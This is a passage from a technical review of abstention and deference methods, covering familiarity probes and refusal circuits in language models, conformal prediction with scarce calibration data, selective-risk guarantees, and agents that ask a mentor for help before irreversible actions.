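Familiarity predicts errors better when the names vary more in popularity. In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used 1,200 real Polish names in ten tiers of Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones. Bielik's largest model answered 6% of questions correctly for names in the least-viewed tier and 68% for those in the most-viewed. Among real names from all tiers, a familiarity probe separated those the model usually got wrong from the rest with an AUROC of 0.76. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement reached 0.81, but the difference could be due to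 chance. The probe needs only one pass through the question, so it can direct a case elsewhere before the model writes anything.

The probe helped somewhat as a scarcity trigger. Bielik was wrong on 84% of the 320 test names, a quarter of which were invented. Using the probe's ranking to choose which names to answer lowered the error rate on answered names (selective risk) to 70%, averaged over all answer rates. Checking agreement between answers worked about as well. An error rate of 70% is still far too high for a system to answer unaided, because a trigger can withhold a weak model's worst answers but can't correct the rest.

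The second study also gives better evidence that the signal reflects exposure. In models with extra Polish training, the probe's scores rose with page views, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which have no special focus on Polish, the correlation was at most 0.11. Those models separated real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished popular names from obscure ones. Brzezinka also compared two Polish models with their versions from before the extra training. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a familiarity score means the same thing in every language or field.

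### Models that answer anyway

Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedge. Both refusals came from the largest Bielik model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters still refused when given the same prompts. It declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 did not consistently decline for any athlete.

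This suggests that abstaining depends on how developers train a model as well as on what its activations contain. The second study supports this but makes the larger Gemma look less cautious. It declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. It seems to have learned to decline questions about biographies in particular. Three other models, from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families, never declined in 1,600 answers each.

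Brzezinka also adjusted Gemma's activations along the direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar athletes. Pushing them toward "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. When they were pushed toward "familiar", the rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. Random adjustments of the same size produced garbled text but no refusals. The familiarity direction can therefore control refusals in Gemma. This doesn't prove that it normally does, because Brzezinka applied the change throughout the answer and the model's ordinary signal may work differently.

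### A correction that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model may answer despite signs that it shouldn't. They tested ten open models on three sets of questions, each of which included some answerable ones. Of the rest, some had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or documents that lacked the necessary information.

Before producing its first word, a model gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues define a margin,

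Δ = (highest score of any ordinary first word) − (highest score of any word that begins an abstention).

The margin Δ predicts that the model will abstain if it is negative and answer otherwise. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so its most probable ordinary word was about 26 times as likely as its most probable way to begin an abstention (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched the model's eventual behavior 97.6% of the time.

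The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had relevant information. But it still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the average for individual models ranged from 11% to 41%.

Each part of a model adds its output to a running total, so the researchers could split the margin into the parts' contributions. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and tuned the gates to make the margin high for answerable questions and low for unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. In a typical model, about 5% of the parts had gates that went against this pressure. Of these, the parts that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and most of those that promoted abstaining were in later ones.

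The late parts acted as a correction but were often too weak to reverse the margin. With these parts amplified up to threefold, the models answered 20% of the unanswerable test questions, down from 30%, but declined 42% of the answerable ones, up from 32%. Even amplifying these parts a thousandfold didn't eliminate the unsupported answers.

The models were thus already making both kinds of error, and pushing them harder toward abstaining mostly replaced one kind with the other. Reducing both required a better way to tell the questions apart. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to do this, using the separate contributions of the parts they had identified. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone. A network trained on randomly chosen parts gained almost nothing. However, a rival detector that used a model's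 full activations reached about 79%, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding these particular parts.

Most of the gain came on answerable questions, where the share that the models would wrongly decline fell from 32% to 13%. The overall accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions they would wrongly answer fell only from about 30% to 25%. For a system that refers cases to a person, the main benefit would be fewer needless referrals, which is valuable if the person's time is scarce. The average gain shrank to 6.9 points on two sets of questions that the network had not seen in training.

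### Beyond names and small models

A question can be unanswerable even when a model has seen a lot of related text. The model may have read a great deal about a topic on which nobody knows the answer, or the question may ask for a detail about a very famous person that the passage omits. The work on the margin shows how a relevant signal can fail to control an answer, but it doesn't test whether models recognize rare cases.

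The other studies mostly test names. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) is an exception. It reports that, in two small models, inputs such as random noise activate far more sparse-autoencoder features than normal text does. This result may not apply to a valuation site, where users rarely enter random noise.

The models were also small. Most had fewer than 15 billion parameters, the largest open one had 35 billion, and the only commercial one was Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, much stronger models had learned nearly all the facts and mainly had trouble recalling them. Nearly every real name may look familiar to these stronger models, so a familiarity score would seldom trigger deference even when recall fails.

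Suppose the valuation site used a language model, and an owner asked for the price of a converted windmill with three bedrooms. The question contains only common words and no unfamiliar names. But few such homes have been sold, and none of these studies tests whether activations reveal that kind of scarcity.

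## Conformal prediction when comparable cases are few

Conformal prediction sets a minimum number of comparable cases, which scores based on distances, word counts or activations do not. It returns a range of prices (or, for classification, a set of labels) that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, although a poor model produces wide ranges. If it uses only cases of the query's own kind and there are too few, the range includes every possible price, which amounts to abstaining.

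### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain for engineers. If α is the share of misses one is willing to accept, the steps are:

1. Train the model, but keep n calibration cases out of the training.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model's prediction fits the true answer. For a price, this can be the percentage error. For a label, it can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
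3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the valuation site has 99 calibration sales and sets α to 0.1, so k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12%, a terrace valued at £300,000 gets a range from £264,000 to £336,000.

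The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. If the cases are exchangeable, the new home's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, the probability that the set contains the true answer, called conformal coverage, is at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

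Rising prices break exchangeability, because the newest sale is then more likely than the others to exceed its valuation. Singling out an unusual home breaks it too. The 90% figure applies to the next request before anyone knows what kind of home it concerns. Once the site knows the home is a windmill, its errors on 99 other homes may be little help in estimating its error on this one.

As with selective risk, an average guarantee can therefore hold while the method fails on rare cases. If 1% of requests concern unusual homes, the site's ranges could miss the price of every unusual home and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 91% of the other homes.

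*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this in a collection of photographs where some classes have far fewer examples than others. With existing methods that train a network to produce small conformal sets, the sets got larger as classes became rarer, but contained the true class less often. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) found that, in hospital records, ordinary conformal prediction reached its 90% target overall but fell short for several clinically important patient groups.

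### The smallest usable group

One remedy is to calibrate each kind of home separately, so that only windmills set the threshold for windmills. The same proof works within each group if the groups are fixed in advance. But a group can have fewer errors than the required rank, k. With two windmills and α = 0.1, k is ⌈3 × 0.9⌉ = 3, but there are only two errors. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as infinite when this happens, so the range includes every price. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues use likewise returns every label.

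The method gives an informative answer only if k is no larger than n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. The smallest usable group therefore has ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 cases, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

This rule is a scarcity trigger that measures support by the number of calibration cases in the group. It does not depend on how well the model has done on those cases, so the site would abstain on a ninth windmill even if it had valued the first eight perfectly. Stricter coverage targets also lead to more abstentions because they require more cases. A hospital that wants 99% coverage for every kind of patient needs at least 99 calibration cases of each kind.

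A programmer could disable the trigger by accident. With four cases and a 90% coverage target, the formula requires the fifth smallest of four errors, which doesn't exist. If the software used the largest error instead, it would return an ordinary-looking range with no warning. With n cases, that range would miss only when the new error was larger than all n earlier ones, so coverage would be n/(n + 1), or 80% with four cases and 67% with two.

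Having just enough cases doesn't make a range reliable either. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine windmills that the site might have sold, but the site has only one set. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the coverage a single set achieves follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For nine cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors, and the distribution is Beta(9, 1). Coverage is below 80% whenever all nine errors are among the smallest 80% of windmill errors, which has a probability of 0.8^9, or about 13%.

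| Cases in the group | Rank used (k) | Average coverage | Chance that actual coverage is below 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 13% |
| 19 | 18 | 90% | 8% |
| 29 | 27 | 90% | 5% |
| 99 | 90 | 90% | 0.3% |

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that even with 100 cases, about 46% of calibration samples give less than 90% coverage, and about 10% give less than 86%. They propose choosing the rank so that coverage reaches a stated minimum with a stated confidence. For at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the site would use the 96th smallest of 100 errors instead of the 91st, which would make the ranges somewhat wider.

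This stronger guarantee also raises the minimum group size from 9 to 29. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 cases without a failure for the same reason. Anyone who owes a guarantee to windmill owners in particular should probably use 29, because those owners depend on the one sample the site has.

### Grouping by answer or by type of error

Groups can also consist of cases with the same true answer, such as all patients who turned out to have a particular disease. Nobody knows a new patient's disease in advance, so the method compares the patient with past cases of each candidate disease. If a disease has only five calibration cases and α is 0.1, its threshold is infinite and it appears in every patient's set. The system then lists the disease as possible for everyone instead of abstaining on particular patients, and doctors would probably learn to ignore the listing. Marani and colleagues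 note that calibrating by class often gives large, uninformative sets for rare classes.

Zhong and colleagues try to avoid small groups by pooling cases on which the model makes similar errors. Their method learns a few typical distributions of the scores, F₁ to F_K, and treats each case as a mixture of them:

F(s | x) = w₁(x)F₁(s) + … + w_K(x)F_K(s).

Here s is a score, x is the case, and the weights w add up to 1. If the site tends to misjudge windmills and houseboats by similar amounts, its errors on houseboats are evidence about its errors on windmills, even though the two look nothing alike. The method converts each score into a percentile of its own mixture, then applies ordinary split conformal prediction to the percentiles. This last step preserves the overall coverage guarantee even if the mixtures are wrong. If they were exactly right, every subgroup would also get the promised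 coverage.

In their experiments, this reduced the differences in coverage between subgroups, and the sets were smaller than those of other methods or about the same size. The drawback for a scarcity trigger is that the final calibration uses all the cases together, so the minimum of nine no longer applies to each kind of home. The site would give a finite range for a windmill however few it had sold, and the range would be only as good as the weights learned from those few sales.

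### Why no method can cover every individual

Ideally, the range for each home would have a 90% chance of containing the price given everything known about that home. Vladimir Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved versions of a result showing that, without assumptions about the data, only essentially uninformative ranges can guarantee this.

To see why, suppose the records are detailed enough for no two homes to match exactly. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the prices of homes almost identical to the one in question. These homes sell for £300,000 in one world and £3 million in the other, but they are so rare that 10,000 past sales probably include none. The site's records would then look the same in both worlds, so it would give the same range. To be right 90% of the time in each world, the range must include each price at least 90% of the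 time. The same argument works for any other price, so the range has to be infinitely long on average.

Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker aim of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of homes. Aiming for 99.9% coverage overall is a crude way to achieve this, because the misses then amount to 0.1% of homes, which is at most a tenth of any such group. They proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

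The argument assumes that near-identical homes can have completely different prices. It fails if we assume that similar homes have similar errors, or if we require coverage only in groups chosen beforehand. Either way, someone must decide which homes count as similar, so conformal prediction still faces the reference class problem. If the site files a windmill under "detached", the windmill gets a range that is right for 90% of detached homes but may be less reliable for windmills.

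### Weighting cases by similarity

Localised conformal prediction avoids sharp group boundaries by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the query. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes one common weighting, w = exp(−r/L), where r is the distance between two embeddings and L is the bandwidth. The query gets a weight of 1, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total.

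The scarcity trigger still works in this version. If the calibration cases have too little weight compared with the query, the accumulated weight doesn't reach 1 − α before the infinite error, and the range includes every price. At α = 0.1, this happens when the calibration weights total less than nine times the query's weight. Nine past cases identical to the query would be just enough, as in the group-wise version.

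Another useful quantity is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. Suppose the query is a windmill and the site has 106 calibration cases: two nearly identical windmills, four chapels and houseboats at a moderate distance, and 100 terraces far away. The table shows the effect of doubling the bandwidth.

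| | Bandwidth L | Bandwidth 2L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of each windmill | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each chapel or houseboat | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Weight of each terrace | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total weight | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Effective sample size | 8.3 | 44 |
| Terraces' share of the total weight | 20% | 67% |
| Range at α = 0.1 | every price | finite |

With the narrow bandwidth, the site abstains. With the wide one, it gives a finite range, and the larger effective sample size makes the threshold less dependent on chance. But two thirds of the weight now comes from terraces, so the range mainly reflects how well the site values terraces. The wide bandwidth has less variance but more bias. A developer who thinks the system abstains too often can widen the bandwidth, and nothing in the output will show that the system is now relying on less similar cases.

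The total weight and the effective sample size measure different things. The ninety distant cases in the earlier kernel example had an effective sample size of 90 but a total weight of only about 1. The site would rightly abstain because none of the ninety is close, whereas a system that checked only the effective sample size would answer.

Ranking neighbors can hide scarcity in a similar way. Feng and colleagues combine two scores, one of which is the position of the first case with the true label when the stored cases are sorted by nearness. Position doesn't reflect how far away a case is, so a windmill's ten nearest neighbors count as much as close matches would, even if all ten are terraces. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that distant, irrelevant neighbors can influence the result in sparse regions, and they add the second score, based on similarity, partly for this reason.

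### How much data local calibration needs

Centering the weights on the query disturbs exchangeability, so the simple guarantee no longer applies without a correction. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, analyze a version by Hore and Barber that avoids this problem by picking a random point near the query and centering the weights there. Given that point, the query's position follows the same distribution that the weights represent, which restores the overall guarantee. But because the point is random, two runs on the same case can give different results, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

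Conrad and colleagues' own contribution, from August 2026, is a bound on how far coverage can stray from 1 − α for individual cases. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the error for every case near the chosen point is at most a constant times

h^β + √(log(4/δ) / (n p h^d)) + log(4/δ) / (n p h^d).

Here h is the bandwidth, d is the number of features, and p is the lowest density of cases in the space. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the distribution of scores changes from one case to the next. The first term is the bias from including cases that differ from the query. The other two come from having few cases nearby, and they grow as h shrinks.

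With the best choice of bandwidth, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of calibration cases and d is the number of features. If β is 1, halving the error takes eight times as many calibration cases with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten.

The impossibility result does not apply to this bound because the bound assumes smoothness. It also assumes that p is greater than zero, so that no region is empty. The bound depends on n and p only through their product, so it is weakest for the rarest cases, and a region with a hundredth of the density needs a hundred times as many cases for the same bound.

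In simulations with three degrees of smoothness, the error in coverage shrank in proportion to n^−0.285, n^−0.320 and n^−0.325, close to the predicted n^−0.250, n^−0.300 and n^−0.333. But the simulations used a single feature whose values were spread evenly, and the threshold was never infinite, so they confirm the predicted rates only in an easy setting and do not test sparse regions.

Conrad and colleagues also analyze a way to make local calibration largely unnecessary. A model can learn how large its errors tend to be for each kind of case, and the score can adjust for this. For example, a model can predict a low and a high price for each home, and the score can measure how far the true price falls outside that range. If those predictions are right, one threshold suits every home, and the bias term disappears from the bound. The terms for having few cases nearby remain, but a wider bandwidth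 can now shrink them without adding bias. The bound also gains a term for errors in the learned predictions, which are likely to be largest for the kinds of homes that are rare in the model's training data.

Small effective sample sizes also make the ranges unstable. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, point out that a method with good average results can still give prediction sets whose size varies widely with the calibration sample, especially when it calibrates locally. They reduce this variation by borrowing labelled data from a related task, such as using data from well-documented low-risk patients to help with scarce high-risk ones. This works only to the extent that patients with the same features have similar outcomes in both groups, so using the method still requires a judgment that the groups are comparable.

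Wang and colleagues use known facts about the whole population instead. If a lender knows what share of all borrowers have low credit scores, it can weight its calibration cases to match that share. In large samples, this never increases the variation in coverage and often reduces it. But the guarantee on average coverage is no longer exact, and the possible shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration cases. A lender with nine cases would be better off with the ordinary method.

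### Language models and the size of the set

For a multiple-choice question, a language model can return a conformal set of options and abstain if the set is large. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether set size is a useful signal on medical exam questions. Larger sets generally went with lower accuracy and more abstentions. Having another model remove key details from the questions affected set size much less than adding an explicit option to abstain, though an extra option can enlarge a set by itself. If removing essential facts barely changes set size, then set size is a weak sign that the model lacks those facts.

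Open-ended questions are harder, because a correct answer can take any number of forms. One approach is to sample many answers and build the prediction set from those. But if the right answer appears among the samples for only 70% of questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the set with a single answer, which the system gives if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system says that it doesn't know.

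Guarantees for such systems can refer to two different error rates. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 50 of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 5% of all questions, but its error rate among the answers it gives (the selective risk) is 50%. Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Yadkori and others as limiting the overall rate, which a system can keep low by answering very few questions. The selective risk is usually the better target because it is the rate that matters to a person who has just received an answer.

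### A guarantee based on a model's internal geometry

Xu and colleagues first use the conformal rank to control how often the model answers. If they want it to answer about half of all questions, they set the threshold near the middle of the calibration scores. They then derive a lower limit on the share of answers that are right:

share right ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Here 1 − α is the intended answer rate, c is the number of calibration questions the model got right, and 1 − β is a lower limit on the share of right answers that the system keeps. This β is unrelated to smoothness. If the model is right on 500 of 1,000 calibration questions, and the system answers half of all questions and keeps 80% of the model's right answers, about 80% of the answers it gives should be right.

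The formula treats c/n as the model's exact accuracy, although it is only an estimate. With 1,000 calibration questions and an accuracy near 50%, the estimate is typically within three percentage points. With 20 questions, it could easily be off by 20 points. Despite what the paper says, the limit is therefore not strictly valid for small samples, where it is least reliable.

The score is based on the model's internal activity. For each word or word piece the model produces, the method measures how much the network's fact-storing parts contribute, how far they turn the internal representation, and whether the result points in a direction typical of right or wrong answers. A small additional model combines these measurements with an ordinary measure of confidence.

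For a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the combined score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 on six sets of questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for confidence alone. Averaged over the six sets, 75% of the answers given under the combined score were right, more than under any other score compared. The other scores were not trained on labelled answers from the same question sets, which accounts for an unknown part of the lead. The added model also learned to predict mistakes of every kind, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the subject was rare in training.

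### A limit on errors among the answers given

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, directly limit the error rate among the answers a model gives, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for image classifiers. They compute an upper bound on the error rate at every candidate threshold and keep the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. If none does, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

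The experiments covered seven open models. The table shows the results on a set of trivia questions, with a target error rate of 5% and the exact binomial bound. Each test used 100 random divisions of the questions into calibration and test cases. The last two columns average over the divisions where the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Divisions with no valid threshold | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
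| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 4.2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 0 | 67% | 3.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 5.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 0 | 57% | 3.7% |

Most models met the target, and the better ones still answered well over half of the questions. Vicuna 7B did worst. The method found a threshold for it in only one division, and the model then missed the target. Similarly, on a set of commonsense questions, the method found a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 divisions, and the model's error rate averaged 5.5%. When a target is barely attainable, the calibration samples that pass tend to be ones where the model did unusually well by luck. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the overall chance of returning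 a bad threshold. A developer who kept drawing new samples until one passed would lose the guarantee.

The experiments also omit a correction that the theorem requires. The proof divides the permitted probability of failure, δ, by the number of candidate thresholds, but the experiments use the full δ for each threshold. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing a procedure that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that procedure normally stops at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the results, though the low error rates in most of the table are good evidence that the method works in practice.

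The choice of bound matters a great deal when cases are few. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, and the model made no errors on the calibration questions it answered. The exact bound requires 59 such questions, while the simpler Hoeffding bound requires 600. On the trivia questions with a 5% target, the Hoeffding bound gave no valid threshold in any division for six of the seven models.

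Neither paper's guarantee treats questions about rare subjects separately, so if those questions are a small enough share of the total, a model can get all of them wrong and still meet its target. A developer could calibrate separately on rare subjects, but would need at least 59 of those questions answered without an error. The developer would also have to define "rare" before seeing the results. Even then, the guarantee would be an average over all the rare subjects.

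## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

AI agents take actions, such as sending money or changing a booking, and good decisions later can't always make up for a bad one. If a website misjudges the price of a windmill, the owner can still get a second opinion before selling, but it is too late once an agent has accepted an offer at that price. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Leading models cancelled the flight first and then found that there was no suitable seat, which left the traveller without a flight.

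### Why caution alone is not enough

Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees try every action and keep what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why this can fail. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can only find out which is which by trying one, and after that it can't switch.

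Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask for help and must either follow an existing policy or abstain. They prove that if inputs can be unusual enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Their own algorithm acts only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones, and abstains where experience has shown that acting does harm. But the agent learns nothing by abstaining, so if every input is far from the familiar ones, it can never safely learn whether acting would have been better.

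### A mentor and an assumption about similarity

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent observes its situation, called a state, at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and μ(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids one. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities across all steps, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

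The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The agent never observes μ, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It has to learn from the mentor's choices, which requires an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

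Suppose the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor did in state s′. The inequality limits how much worse this can be than doing what the mentor would do in s. The limit is a constant L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.02, copying adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

### When the agent asks

The algorithm in the 2025 paper includes a scarcity trigger based on distance. Suppose an agent accepts or declines offers for homes, with an experienced broker as its mentor. For each offer, it does the following:

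1. A default learner proposes an action. It gives more weight to candidate policies that have matched the broker's past answers.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about. It considers only those where the broker chose the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If that distance is above a threshold ε, the agent asks the broker, follows the answer and stores the case.
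4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to improve the default learner.

Because of the second step, support depends on the action as well as the case. If the learner proposes accepting an offer for a windmill, and the broker has accepted offers only for terraces, the agent asks. If the broker declines, the agent can then decline a similar offer for a similar windmill without asking, but it would still ask before accepting one.

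A single nearby case is enough here because each stored case is a trusted mentor's decision, and the similarity assumption lets the agent apply that decision to nearby situations. Ruling out a 10% failure rate took 29 cases without a failure because those cases were outcomes, which depend partly on luck.

Suppose the default learner disagrees with the mentor at most R times. When it disagrees in a familiar state, the agent takes an action that the mentor took in a state within distance ε, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total added risk is therefore at most LεR. A smaller ε makes each mistake less harmful but makes the agent ask for help more often.

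### The guarantee and its conditions

The 2025 paper also covers reward-seeking agents whose actions affect which states come next. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier guarantees applied only to how well an agent acted in the states it had reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as performing perfectly because no action available there would be better.

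Both regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero as T grows. Its average regret per step also approaches zero, which means it eventually does almost as well as its mentor.

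An agent that does as well as its mentor may still be unsafe if the mentor is reckless. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. This leaves open whether real people meet that standard.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The 2024 paper proves that similarity alone isn't enough, using a construction with a single feature. Suppose the feature's range is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss in each decides which of two actions is right. If L is 1, a wrong action adds an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that has asked in only a few sections will be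 wrong about half a million times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−12.5), or 0.0004%, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

### Many dimensions and misleading distances

The agent may need to ask for help roughly once in every small region to have a stored case near every possible state. A unit square divided into cells 0.1 wide has 100 cells, but a ten-dimensional cube divided the same way has 10 billion. At one question per second, the agent would need over 300 years to cover them all. Real states may occupy only a small part of the cube, but the theorem's guarantee also weakens quickly as dimensions are added. Halving the bound on the share of steps spent asking takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about four million times as many in ten.

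Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely useful in high dimensions and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent existing data at the start so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space. This would help with common states, but the existing data is likely to lack rare ones.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can measure distances perfectly and that the distances reflect what matters. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. But suppose the risk jumps at 3 mm, so a doctor leaves smaller spots alone and orders a biopsy for larger ones. If skipping a needed biopsy adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, L must be at least 2 for spots 0.1 mm apart and at least 200 for spots 0.001 mm apart, and no finite L works for every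 pair.

An agent with a threshold of 0.15 mm would treat the 3.1 mm spot as familiar. Its default learner might eventually learn the 3 mm rule from the doctor's answers, but until then the distance check wouldn't prevent the mistake. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but the encoding's designer must then already know about the jump, which is the kind of thing the agent was supposed to learn from its mentor.

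### Asking when candidate explanations disagree

An agent can also ask for help when the rules that still fit its data disagree, rather than when a case is far from those it has seen. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced this approach with the example of a route planner. Three numbers describe each road, and the road's cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The planner has found that a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can work out by subtraction that a road described by (0, 1, 1) costs 2, although it has never used such a road. It can't work out the cost of (0, 0, 1), because weights that fit its data equally well give different answers, so it reports that it doesn't know. A strict distance threshold would treat both roads as unfamiliar.

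This reduces the number of questions, but only if the true rule is among the candidates. Requiring a learner never to be wrong can also force it to abstain very often. Suppose the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, chosen from 40 yes-or-no features. A learner that may guess can find the rule with at most 41 mistakes, whereas one that may never be wrong might have to abstain on the order of a million times.

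In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) prove a related limit for a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary can insert unusual ones. Even for some very simple classes of rules, the adversary can force any learner to make either about 31 mistakes or 500 needless abstentions on average over a million inputs. The learner can make fewer mistakes only by accepting more needless abstentions, and vice versa.

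*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a Bayesian agent that keeps many models of the world and assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. To decide whether to ask its mentor for help, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks for help when the mentor's value exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7 and the agent's is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks 30% of the time.

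The plausible models tend to make different predictions in an unfamiliar state, which lowers the worst-case value and makes the agent more likely to ask for help. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of asking approaches zero while the agent comes to do at least as well as its mentor. Designers can also make the agent pessimistic enough that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if they couldn't have described the event in advance. But the calculation is intractable in general, so designers can only approximate this agent. Plaut and colleagues chose distances partly to avoid this problem.

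### Testing unfamiliarity as a trigger

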